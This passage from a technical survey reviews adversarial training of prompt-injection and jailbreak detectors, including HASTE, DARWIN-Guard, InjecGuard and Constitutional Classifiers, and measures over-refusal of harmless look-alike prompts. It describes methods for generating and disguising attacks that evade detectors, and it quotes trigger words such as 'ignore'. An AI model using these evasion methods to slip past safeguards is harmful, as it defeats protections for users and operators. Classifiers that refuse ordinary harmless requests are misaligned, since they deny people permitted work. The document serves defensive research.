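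The balance between the classes also changed, from 65% hateful texts in the first round to a nearly even split in later rounds. The effect is visible on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test sentences built around known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers. After training on the first round, the classifier got 91% of the hateful sentences right but only 67% of the harmless ones, on which the original classifier had done better. The final classifier got 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones right. HateCheck is not an entirely independent test, since the 22 kinds of difficult text covered similar weaknesses.

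With so few annotators, the classifier could also learn their habits. Some reused a sentence template and changed only the group it named, which made the texts easy to classify until the researchers banned templates. The classifier also did substantially worse on texts by annotators who had written none of the training data, so the researchers drew about half of each test set from those annotators.

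### How long it takes to find another failure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a classifier that would almost never miss a catastrophic failure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, they used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for such failures. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The classifier then rejected that sentence if it introduced an injury to a character.

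To set the threshold, the researchers asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, then chose the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories. It was between 0.0017 and 0.0021, depending on the version of the classifier. At these thresholds, each version missed only 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injuries in a large sample of ordinary story text, but also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages.

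The many false alarms did little damage because the language model could write another sentence. A prompt detector can't replace a user's request with another one, so a similarly cautious threshold would make it unusable for most purposes.

The original classifier missed only 2 of the 2,447 injuries, so the ordinary test left almost no room for improvement. Ziegler and colleagues instead measured how long paid contractors took to find a new failure. They had collected training examples in three rounds. In the first, people wrote stories by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, a forerunner of later automatic loops. In the third, people used an editing tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word listed possible replacements, ranked by how far they lowered the score.

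| Method of attack | Minutes per failure, original classifier | Minutes per failure, after all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 | 44 |
| With the editing tool | 13 | 26 |

Training doubled the time people needed to find an error, with or without the tool. But using the tool nearly cancelled that benefit, because someone using it against the retrained classifier needed 26 minutes, not much longer than someone working by hand had needed against the original.

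The remaining failures also seemed less serious. In small samples, the original classifier's worst failure involved a character who had lost a hand, while the retrained classifier's worst failure only implied a death, by placing a character's father in the afterlife. However, when the researchers used the tool themselves with different strategies, they found failures in which injuries were stated directly. How long it takes to find a failure therefore depends on who is searching as well as on the classifier.

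Texts that fooled the retrained classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so the training had fixed some errors and introduced few new ones.

### Does the data help other models?

Texts written to fool one model may be useful only for that model. Adversarial NLI provides some evidence of this. After training on the same data, another model, XLNet, scored 2 to 4 points higher than RoBERTa on the rounds that people had written to fool RoBERTa. But much of the benefit did transfer. When Nie and colleagues trained BERT on the second round, which workers had written to fool RoBERTa, BERT's accuracy on that round's test set rose from 32.6% to 45.2%.

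Examples written to fool a weaker model can be almost as useful for training as examples written to fool the model being trained. *Beat the AI* (2020) tested RoBERTa on reading questions that it could not answer after ordinary training. RoBERTa's F1 score on these questions was 39.9 after training on questions written to fool BiDAF, an older and much weaker network, and 41.0 after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself.

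A more serious objection is that people trying to fool a model write an unusual mixture of texts. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, 2021). They assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages that would fool BERT, that would fool a similar network called ELECTRA, or with no model involved. They paid workers in the first two groups a bonus for each question the model got wrong. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

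Training on adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial tests, where RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher than when it was trained on ordinary questions. On twelve other datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better, and for BERT it was significantly better on nine. The main exception was DROP, which was also collected adversarially.

The mix of questions had changed. Among 1,130 questions written without a model, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers asked about them less often. People attacking a prompt detector may likewise concentrate on whatever works in one setting, such as the email assistant in the LLMail-Inject contest.

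Keeping the questions that failed to fool the model also helped. After training on questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 60.0% of questions in SQuAD, a widely used collection. After training on a random sample of all the questions the same workers wrote, it reached 65.4%, close to the 66.4% it reached with ordinary questions. Adding adversarial questions to the original training data, rather than using them alone, also reduced the disadvantage on several collections. Kaushik and colleagues suggest asking workers to edit existing questions, much as Vidgen's annotators edited existing texts, so that the mixture of questions changes less.

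Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier experiments had stopped after too few rounds. They ran 20 rounds on just ten passages, asking workers to write sentences that did or did not follow from a passage. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. Researchers also wrote a test set of about 1,000 sentences on the same passages, without using a model.

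Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but by the twentieth, data from the retrained loop gave higher accuracy than ordinary data. The model trained on the loop's data reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The loop's data also worked better for a different network, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with it, compared with 84.6% with data written against the fixed model and 83.1% with ordinary data.

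These results are consistent with the randomised experiment because they come from tests on the same ten passages as the training data. On two unrelated collections, Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference between the three kinds of data. A long search can therefore cover one subject more thoroughly without making the classifier better on others. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much, mainly because people took longer to write and check it.

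## Can an automatic loop teach a detector the attacks it misses?

People find a classifier's errors slowly, even with an editing tool like the one Ziegler's contractors used. A program can write and test candidate attacks much faster, so several groups have built loops in which language models replace the human writers.

Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024), in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, took an early step in this direction without using a loop. They trained a small classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield, on ordinary examples and on copies of them with random strings added at the end. Adding such strings to the test texts then lowered its F1 score by at most 0.2 points, whereas an older classifier's score fell from 70.5 to 47.2. But because the strings were random, the training did not target the classifier's own errors.

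HASTE, which Chen and colleagues built at the security company Palo Alto Networks, does look for them.

### From seed prompts to mined attacks

The loop has six steps:

1. Collect about 4,500 malicious prompts from real use, public test collections, internal findings and hacking contests. Label each one as role play, objective manipulation (presenting a harmful goal as an innocent one), obfuscation or other. Set 1,000 aside for the final test and keep 3,500 as seeds.
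2. Show five prompts to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and have it write a new one based on them.
3. Send the new prompt to a target model, also GPT-4o, and have a judge model rate the prompt and the reply together from 1 to 10. A refusal gets a 1.
4. In some configurations, "fuzz" the prompts, which means altering their surface automatically. The program can paraphrase them, change capitals, spacing and punctuation at random, or put them in a different text format.
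5. Add an equal number of harmless prompts from a separate collection of about 40,000, and set a fifth of the mixture aside for testing.
6. Test the detector on that fifth, collect the attacks it misses, and use them as examples in step 2 of the next round.

The detector was an open model from ProtectAI, built on DeBERTa, a variant of BERT. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to choose the five examples in step 2: five seeds, three seeds and two missed attacks, or five missed attacks. They included the mix because a generator given only missed attacks may keep producing the same narrow kind of attack.

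When step 4 is switched on, the program also fuzzes the harmless prompts. If odd capitals appeared only in attacks, the detector could learn them as a shortcut. When both classes contain them, the gradients on that feature largely cancel, as they did for "horror" in the matched film reviews.

The labels are less reliable. The judge in step 3 scores whether an attack worked, not whether the prompt is an attack. In the first round, 65% of the generated prompts scored 1, which is the score for both harmless prompts and attacks so obvious that GPT-4o refused them. The paper twice gives the cut-off for keeping a prompt as 2, but elsewhere gives it as 1, which would keep every prompt. The judge also runs before the fuzzing, so nothing checks whether a paraphrased attack is still an attack. Morris and colleagues found that many synonym swaps failed a check of this kind. Some of the attacks the detector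 seems to miss may therefore be harmless prompts that it classified correctly.

### Why the fixed detector failed

Chen and colleagues first ran ten rounds against the original detector without retraining it. Its accuracy started at 95.91%. By round ten it had changed as follows:

| Examples shown to the generator | No fuzzing | Paraphrase only | All three kinds of fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seeds | 93.49% | 66.16% | 71.81% |
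| Three seeds, two missed attacks | 83.54% | 57.18% | 70.47% |
| Five missed attacks | 55.21% | 31.76% | 61.35% |

Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first round. With five missed attacks and paraphrasing, accuracy fell to 37.00% after one round, then fell only another 5 points over the next nine.

Chen and colleagues describe the fall to 31.76% as a reduction of about 64% in the detection of malicious prompts. But half of the test prompts were harmless, according to their own account of step 5, and on such a set

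$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}{2}.$$

A detector that missed every attack and raised no false alarms would score 50%. This detector scored 31.76%, so its false-positive rate was 36.5 percentage points higher than its recall. It therefore flagged at least 36.5% of the harmless prompts.

Fuzzing is the likely cause of these false alarms. On the separate held-out test, the original detector got 70.4% of harmless prompts right, but only 27.6% after all three kinds of fuzzing. It still caught between 92% and 98% of the fuzzed attacks, depending on their type, which is about as many as before. Fuzzing hid very few attacks from this detector but made a great many harmless prompts look like attacks. (Chen and colleagues report no such breakdown for paraphrasing alone, which lowered accuracy the most.)

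Mining without fuzzing left the harmless prompts unaltered, so missed attacks should account for almost all of the fall in accuracy from 95.91% to 55.21%. The initial accuracy implies a false-positive rate of at most 8.2%. If the rate stayed within that limit, the detector caught only 10% to 19% of the mined attacks.

These calculations depend on the test set being balanced, and there is some reason to doubt that it was, because the same detector scored 95.91% at the start of the loop but 82.12% on the held-out set. The harmless prompts in the held-out set may have been harder. Or the figures from the loop may count only attacks, contrary to the paper's description, in which case 31.76% is the recall. But then it would be odd that all three kinds of fuzzing lowered the figure from about 95% to 72% in the loop and had almost no effect on recall in the held-out test.

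### What retraining changed

Chen and colleagues retrained the detector on the prompts collected by round five and again by round ten. The table shows its accuracy on the held-out set at those two points, compared with 82.12% before retraining:

| Examples shown to the generator | No fuzzing | Paraphrase only | All three kinds of fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seeds | 81.06% → 92.80% | 93.94% → 94.14% | 92.22% → 93.13% |
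| Three seeds, two missed attacks | 92.82% → 93.74% | 93.94% → 93.84% | 93.74% → 94.44% |
| Five missed attacks | 93.62% → 93.96% | 93.23% → 94.24% | 92.93% → 93.03% |

By round ten, every configuration scored between 92.80% and 94.44%. Paraphrasing without mining reached 94.14%, 0.3 points below the best result, or three prompts in a thousand. Neither mining recipe consistently beat the other.

The clearest gain from mining is that the detector reaches high accuracy in fewer rounds. Without fuzzing, both mining recipes were at about 93% by round five, while plain generation was at 81.06%. But paraphrasing was just as fast without mining, so mining saved rounds only compared with plain generation. The paper gives a single accuracy for each configuration and doesn't explain why plain generation gained almost 12 points between rounds five and ten. Repeated training runs would show how much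 of that gain was due to chance.

Chen and colleagues argue that detectors trained on the harder attacks may be more robust in ways that the held-out set is too easy to reveal. That is possible, but the breakdown by type of prompt suggests that the improvement was mostly of another kind. The paper describes the seed collection, from which the held-out set came, as entirely malicious. The breakdown nevertheless includes harmless prompts, and the totals add up only if they make up about half of the set. The false-positive rates at round five were:

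| Detector | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.6% |
| Retrained on plain generation | 36.5% |
| Retrained on generation with all fuzzing | 12.8% |
| Retrained with five missed attacks | 10.3% |
| Retrained with three seeds and two missed attacks | 9.7% |

Recall had much less room to improve, because the original detector already caught between 92.8% and 97.6% of each type of attack. Mining added between 0.4 and 6.2 points. Roughly nine tenths of the gain in accuracy from mining therefore came from fewer false alarms, even though the loop was designed to find missed attacks. The harmless prompts added in step 5 probably helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because plain generation used them too and made false alarms more common at first.

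(The breakdown itself may contain mistakes. It gives identical figures for each mining recipe with and without fuzzing, although the overall accuracies differ.)

Recall on fuzzed prompts mostly got worse. After retraining with three seeds and two missed attacks, the detector caught 88.2% of fuzzed role-play attacks, down from 98.4%, so it missed about seven times as many. Its false-positive rate on fuzzed harmless prompts fell from 72.4% to 9.7%. Most users would welcome that trade, but raising the original detector's threshold might have achieved part of it without retraining. Comparing the two detectors' recall at the same false-positive rate would show how much better the retrained one separates attacks from harmless prompts.

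### Searching again after the detector has changed

Chen and colleagues ran all ten rounds of HASTE against the original detector, so we don't know how well a retrained detector would resist newly mined attacks. After Yoo and Qi retrained BERT, most of the old rewrites no longer fooled it but most new ones did, which is a reason for caution.

Attackers who adapt to a defense generally do better than fixed tests suggest. *CoDeL* (2026) trains a defense for AI agents against planted instructions. An attacker that kept learning while the defense stayed the same raised its success rate from 27% to 66%. When the defense instead learned against a fixed set of attacks, their success rate fell from 40% to 4.5% within three rounds.

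Unlike HASTE, *FORK* (2026) tests every version of its attacker against every version of its guardrail, after training the two in turn for four updates each. The attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% with the first guardrail update and to 32.7% with the second, but the last two updates brought no further improvement. Which attacker was strongest depended on the guardrail, and for most guardrails it wasn't the newest, so testing against only the newest attacker can miss weaknesses that an older one would expose. The results come from the 65 cases used in training, where each case is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so they describe how training went and can't predict success on new cases.

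*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether continuing the loop matters. Its detector, DARWIN-Guard, starts from Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and trains for 20 rounds. In each round, a program disguises prompts until the current detector misclassifies them, making up to 20 attempts per prompt. If every attempt fails, it uses the last one. The detector then trains on the results, and the next round attacks the updated version.

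The target class is wider than HASTE's. DARWIN-Guard flags harmful requests whether or not they use a trick, so its recall isn't comparable with that of a detector for jailbreaks and injections. Comparisons between its own variants are more useful. Qi and colleagues gave each variant the same training budget and number of examples, and averaged recall over nine collections of harmful prompts:

| Training | Average recall |
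|---|---|
| Fixed set of examples, generated in advance by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New examples each round, attacker fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New examples each round, attacker fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| New strategies each round, but no feedback from the current detector | 91.7% |
| Full loop | 95.0% |

The final attacker also had 200 strategies. Using them against the current detector in every round added 2.9 points over using them once in advance, and letting the attacker develop along with the detector added another 2.5. Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern with human writers. The strongest other classifier in the comparison had an average recall of 89.0%, and Qwen3Guard itself had 84.7%.

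Qi and colleagues also kept some families of attack, grouped by how they work instead of by wording, out of the whole process. An early version of DARWIN-Guard missed 54% of these attacks and the final version missed 26%. With a fixed pool of 50 strategies, the detector still missed 49%. The loop evidently helped the detector catch kinds of attack it had never seen. But these attacks were written in advance, without feedback from the detector, so an attacker who could keep trying would probably do better.

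### Disguising harmless prompts as well

DARWIN-Guard's training program disguises harmless prompts in the same ways as harmful ones. This goes further than HASTE's fuzzing, which alters harmless prompts but is not designed to make the detector fail. Each round uses 25 disguised harmful prompts and 225 disguised harmless ones, along with the original of each. Another language model discards any rewrite that has changed the task or the correct label. The remaining rewrites keep the label of their source, however the detector classifies them.

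Qi and colleagues measured what the harmless half of the training contributed by removing parts of it. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the detector let through. PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks, and JBB-Benign contains harmless prompts meant to provoke unnecessary refusals:

| Training | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
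| Only harmful prompts disguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts at all | 58.2% | 25.0% |

When only the harmful prompts were disguised, the detector flagged 18.5% of ordinary household questions, about fifteen times as many as with the full training. The rate was this high even though the undisguised harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection designed to expose excessive refusals. Recall on harmful prompts rose in both reduced versions. Qi and colleagues suggest that these versions were just more cautious, and the false alarms support that explanation. Judging the loop by recall alone would have favored the version that flagged 42% of household questions.

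The full version of DARWIN-Guard let through nearly all of the prompts in six standard collections, but those are mostly school-style questions and puzzles that few detectors should flag. It flagged a fifth of the prompts in JBB-Benign, which is a harder test. YuFeng-XGuard, the next best classifier that Qi and colleagues name, flagged 41%.

### Are the hardest attacks the best ones to train on?

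HASTE's mining recipes change which prompts the generator imitates, so they don't isolate the effect of choosing hard examples. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They trained the language model itself to refuse attacks, without a separate detector, and tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion.

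For each model, Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each reply was harmful, and the share of harmful replies served as the measure of the prompt's difficulty. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful reply at least once but not every time, which left about 2,400 for each model. Prompts that never worked gave the model nothing to learn, and the handful that always worked left no safe reply to use as the training target. Dropping the prompts that always worked removes the most extreme examples, as FaceNet's semi-hard rule does, though for a different reason.

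One copy of the model then trained on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. A prompt in both halves had the same safe reply as its target. Two further copies saw the same attacks alternating with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The table shows the results on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes:

| Training | 8B: attacks that succeeded | 8B: look-alikes refused | 3B: attacks that succeeded | 3B: look-alikes refused |
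|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without harmless look-alikes in training, hard selection differed little from random selection, because both copies of the model refused almost anything that resembled a jailbreak. When training included look-alikes, hard selection lowered the attack success rate by about 3 points compared with random selection. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless look-alikes by 19 points for the larger model and 14 for the smaller. On a second collection, the increases were 11 and 18 points.

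Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest attacks push the model towards refusing anything shaped like a jailbreak, whereas a random half includes easier attacks that teach finer distinctions. The harmless examples may also contribute, since both cases used the same look-alikes and nobody had selected them for difficulty. The same imbalance between hard positives and ordinary negatives raised false alarms in Dinan's filter for offensive messages. An experiment that selected hard examples from both classes would help to separate the two explanations.

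*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in commercial use that the security company Sangfor uses to update a detector with 1.7 billion parameters. When staff confirm that a new kind of attack or harmful content has got past the detector, language models generate about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. A detector facing something unfamiliar tends to flag nearly everything or miss nearly everything, so the system runs the current detector on the new examples and shifts the training set towards the class the detector gets wrong. In an ablation, reversing that shift made the updated detector worse.

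The company reports that the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps in two months without anyone taking over. Each update took 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Unlike HASTE's loop, this one starts from failures in real use, so it can't prepare the detector for attacks nobody has tried yet, but it also doesn't train it on attacks that only a generator would write.

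## How are harmless prompts that look malicious built, and do they reduce false alarms?

DARWIN-Guard raised far fewer false alarms when its training program applied disguises from attacks to harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Researchers can also write harmless prompts that look malicious from scratch, starting either from single words that are common in attacks or from a written policy on what a classifier should allow.

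### One harmless sentence with "ignore" in it

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, gave the detector ProtectAI v2 the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" The detector classified it as an injection, although it contains no instructions to a model. The detector probably learned to rely on the word "ignore" because it appears in many attacks and few harmless prompts in the training data. Li and Liu use the term "over-defense" for flagging harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks.

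They support this diagnosis with the network's attention weights, which measure how much it draws on each word. ProtectAI v2 gave "ignore" an extremely high weight, while their own detector spread the weight over the whole sentence. This is only indirect evidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) notes that attention doesn't show which words change a classifier's score. Hiding one word at a time and rescoring the text is a more direct test.

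Two earlier collections contain harmless prompts that can cause similar mistakes. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has harmless prompts with risky-sounding words and unsafe ones for comparison. It tests for excessive caution about harmful content, so it suits content guards, which are classifiers that flag harmful requests whether or not the requests use a trick. Lek and colleagues showed XSTest prompts to several content guards, adding a tenth of the prompt at a time, and recorded the score after each step. The scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious fragment appeared, such as "credit card details" in a request for them.

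WildJailbreak, which Gupta and colleagues used as a test, includes adversarial harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks in their overall form. They use the same role play and elaborate framing but ask for something innocent. When Gupta and colleagues added prompts of this kind to the training data, their models refused far fewer harmless prompts, but more attacks succeeded.

### From word counts to test sentences

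Li and Liu's test set, NotInject, applies the idea behind XSTest to injection detectors. Shire and Kim would call its prompts "hard-benign". Li and Liu built the set in three steps.

First, they counted the words in a collection of injections and in a collection of ordinary harmless prompts, and ranked each list from the most to the least frequent word. For each word $w$ they computed

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w),$$

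where $R_b$ is its rank in the harmless text and $R_m$ its rank in the attacks. A large positive value means that the word ranks much higher among attacks. Some invented ranks show what the formula picks out:

| Word | Rank in harmless text | Rank in attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ignore | 2,600 | 40 | 2,560 |
| parchment | 9,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

The formula ranks "ignore" high, but it ranks "parchment" even higher. Most words far down the frequency list occur only once or twice, so a couple of extra occurrences can move a word by thousands of places. The formula's raw list therefore needs filtering.

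In the second step, Li and Liu used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to check whether each word was especially frequent in attacks. Three people with security expertise then scored the remaining words, and Li and Liu kept the 113 trigger words with an average score above 3.

In the third step, GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences: 113 with one of these words, 113 with two and 113 with three. They include everyday questions, technical questions, fiction and some text in other languages, such as Chinese and Russian. The language model checked the sentences for anything that could work as an injection, and people then reviewed them.

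No detector was used to choose the words or sentences, so the 339 sentences were only candidates for hard negatives. Many detectors did flag them, however. The table shows the share of texts that each system classified correctly. The attacks come from the existing test collections PINT and BIPIA, and the ordinary harmless prompts come from PINT and WildGuard.

| System | NotInject | Ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks |
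|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Every NotInject sentence is harmless, so accuracy on it is 100% minus the false-positive rate. A detector that never flagged anything would score 100%, so the first column means little without the third. Llama Guard 3, a content guard, scores highest on NotInject but misses nearly three quarters of the attacks.

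Readers need the second column to tell how much the trigger words matter. Prompt Guard flagged 99% of NotInject, but it also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless prompts, so most of its false alarms don't depend on trigger words. ProtectAI v2 is a clearer case of over-defense, since it flagged 14% of ordinary prompts and 43% of NotInject. InjecGuard, the detector that Li and Liu trained, flagged 14% of ordinary prompts and 13% of NotInject. Trigger words don't make it more likely to flag a harmless prompt, but it still flags about one in seven.

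Li and Liu rank the systems by the average of the three columns, on which InjecGuard scores 83.5% and ProtectAI v2 63.8%. The 30.8% improvement they report is relative; the difference is about 20 percentage points. Because two of the three columns measure accuracy on harmless text and only one measures accuracy on attacks, a detector that let everything through would average 66.7%, which is higher than ProtectAI v2's score.

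### Scoring every token on its own

InjecGuard owes its low rate of false alarms on NotInject mainly to a training method called Mitigating Over-defense for Free, or MOF. "Free" means that nobody has to collect a set of false alarms first. The method works as follows:

1. Train a detector in the ordinary way. Li and Liu used DeBERTa, the same kind of network as ProtectAI v2, with 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 injections.
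2. Give the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and list those that it flags. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a network takes as input.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around random combinations of one, two or three of the flagged tokens, and check the results with a language model.
4. Add the sentences to the training data and train a new detector from scratch.

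A single token can't be an injection, so every flag in step 2 is an error and nobody has to label anything. Sung and Poggio had the same advantage when they ran their face detector on pictures without faces. Unlike the word count behind NotInject, step 2 tests the detector itself, so it can find trigger words that nobody would have guessed.

If a classifier adds up one weight per word, the check in step 2 would reveal each word's weight. Suppose the raw score starts at −2 and "ignore" adds 3. Alone, "ignore" gets a raw score of 1 and a probability of 0.73, so the classifier flags it. Now suppose "previous" and "instructions" add 1.5 each. Alone, each gets a raw score of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38, so neither is flagged. Together they reach 0.73, so the classifier flags "The previous owner left instructions for the boiler." The check misses this pair because it scores tokens one by one.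 A network such as DeBERTa is harder to predict, because it may score a lone token differently from the same token in a sentence.

Li and Liu tested the parts of the method separately. Their ablation also includes 435 extra injections that they generated in 17 formats, such as emails, tables and log files, because some formats that attackers often use were rare in the open data. The figures are again shares of texts classified correctly:

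| Training | NotInject | Ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data only | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| Open data and extra injections | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Open data and MOF | 89.4% | 84.7% | 71.6% |
| Open data, extra injections and MOF | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The 435 injections, about 0.6% of the training data, raised recall by nearly 6 points but also made the detector flag 37 more of the 339 NotInject sentences. Dinan's filter for offensive messages showed the same effect when its new training data contained hard examples of only one class. Adding MOF's 1,000 harmless sentences made the detector classify 78 more NotInject sentences correctly, without lowering recall.

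The gain depended on retraining from scratch. When Li and Liu instead continued to train the finished detector, accuracy on NotInject rose only from 64.3% to 68.1%. They also tried an existing method for weakening shortcuts, which changes the training procedure and adds no examples. It raised accuracy on NotInject to 86.7%, almost as high as MOF did, but recall fell from 76.0% to 65.5%. A detector needs words such as "ignore" to recognise attacks, and training on harmless sentences that contain them may let it keep using those words in combination with others.

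MOF's results on NotInject are probably inflated. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the 1,000 training sentences, from the same instructions and with the same one, two or three required words, so the detector could have learned to recognize the style of these sentences. The gain on ordinary harmless prompts from other sources is smaller, at 4.4 points, but more convincing.

### The same trigger words inside an application

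NotInject's sentences stand alone, but a detector in use often screens requests to one particular application. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) placed NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests to six assistants, which cover shopping, travel, films, shares, Covid questions and Python code. Each prompt starts with a normal request, continues with a linking phrase that contains a trigger word, and ends with a second harmless request. In one example, a question about Python functions is followed by "Also, once that's obeyed" and a request for a small demonstration. The attacks have the same three parts, but they end with a malicious instruction and use linking phrases without the usual trigger words.

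ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% of the harmless requests to the Python assistant and 82% of those to the travel assistant. Its false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on the text around the trigger words. Prompt Guard flagged at least 99.7% of harmless requests in every application except Python, where it flagged 24%. GPT-4o's false-positive rates were much lower, between 3% and 13%, but it had also written the test prompts.

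The results for InjecGuard are hard to believe. In five of the six applications, it flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts and missed at least 98% of the attacks. A detector that is too strict or too lenient would make only one of these errors so often, but InjecGuard got almost every answer backwards. Kholkar and Ahuja don't explain why. The evaluation may have swapped InjecGuard's two output labels in those five applications. With the labels swapped back, its false-positive rate on film and share questions would be 0.88%, the same rate reported for Python.

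A second result supports the same conclusion. Fmops flagged nothing in CAPTURE, though it had flagged about 65% of ordinary harmless prompts in Li and Liu's test. Until somebody repeats the CAPTURE experiment, citing it as evidence that MOF fails inside applications would be unwise.

Kholkar and Ahuja then trained their own detectors, called CaptureGuard, for three of the applications. They combined the open data behind InjecGuard with prompts from their own generator. On new prompts from the same generator, CaptureGuard flagged at most 2.05% of the harmless ones and missed at most 0.15% of the attacks. But on NotInject it got only 79.0% right, compared with 87.3% for InjecGuard, even though its harmless training prompts contained NotInject's own trigger words. One reason may be the balance of the generated training prompts, which included 1,274 attacks and only 339 harmless requests. Another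 is that a detector can learn to recognise a generator's phrasing, which doesn't help it with sentences from another source.

### Guards of 2026 on NotInject

By 2026, several guards had almost perfect scores on NotInject. Lek and colleagues tested LLaDA-Guard, which they built, and seven older content guards. The table counts the false alarms for five of the eight, out of 113 sentences in each column:

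| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 |

False alarms rise with the number of trigger words, as expected if each word adds to the score. But all eight systems look for harmful content, which the word "ignore" doesn't suggest, so NotInject is an easier test for them than for an injection detector. Llama Guard 3 raised one false alarm here, which matches its 99.7% in Li and Liu's test, where it missed most of the attacks. Lek and colleagues don't report how many injections LLaDA-Guard catches, so its perfect score doesn't show that it can tell injections from harmless text.

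LLaDA-Guard's design is still relevant, since Lek and colleagues meant it to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Most guards read a prompt and predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the prompt $x$ and measures how well it can reconstruct them when told that the prompt is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. Its raw score is the difference:

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}).$$

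Every word contributes to this score, so a single suspicious fragment should have less influence. To isolate the effect of reconstruction, Lek and colleagues also made the same trained network predict the verdict directly. On XSTest, the F1 score was 88.8% with reconstruction and 88.6% without it. Reconstruction helped more on other collections, especially when the guard classified a model's replies, but the comparison doesn't include NotInject.

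PHTest, a harder test for content guards, contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard let 87.9% of them through and WildGuard 77.0%. The largest ShieldGemma model let 98.0% through because it rarely flags anything at the standard threshold. Its F1 score on XSTest, which also contains unsafe prompts, was only 41.2%.

### Writing the rules first

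A list of trigger words doesn't specify which requests a classifier should allow, so some developers first write a policy and then generate both harmful and harmless examples from it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calls this policy a constitution, which lists the kinds of content that are allowed and not allowed. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The classifiers protect Anthropic's language model Claude. They target harmful scientific content, especially about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whether or not a prompt uses a jailbreak.

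Claude generated prompts and replies for every kind of content in the constitution. Anthropic then had these translated into other languages and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and used them to train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. To limit false alarms, it also trained both classifiers on a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor.

An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions, but it refused too many harmless queries. The improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic doesn't say on this page how much of the improvement came from the harmless training data.

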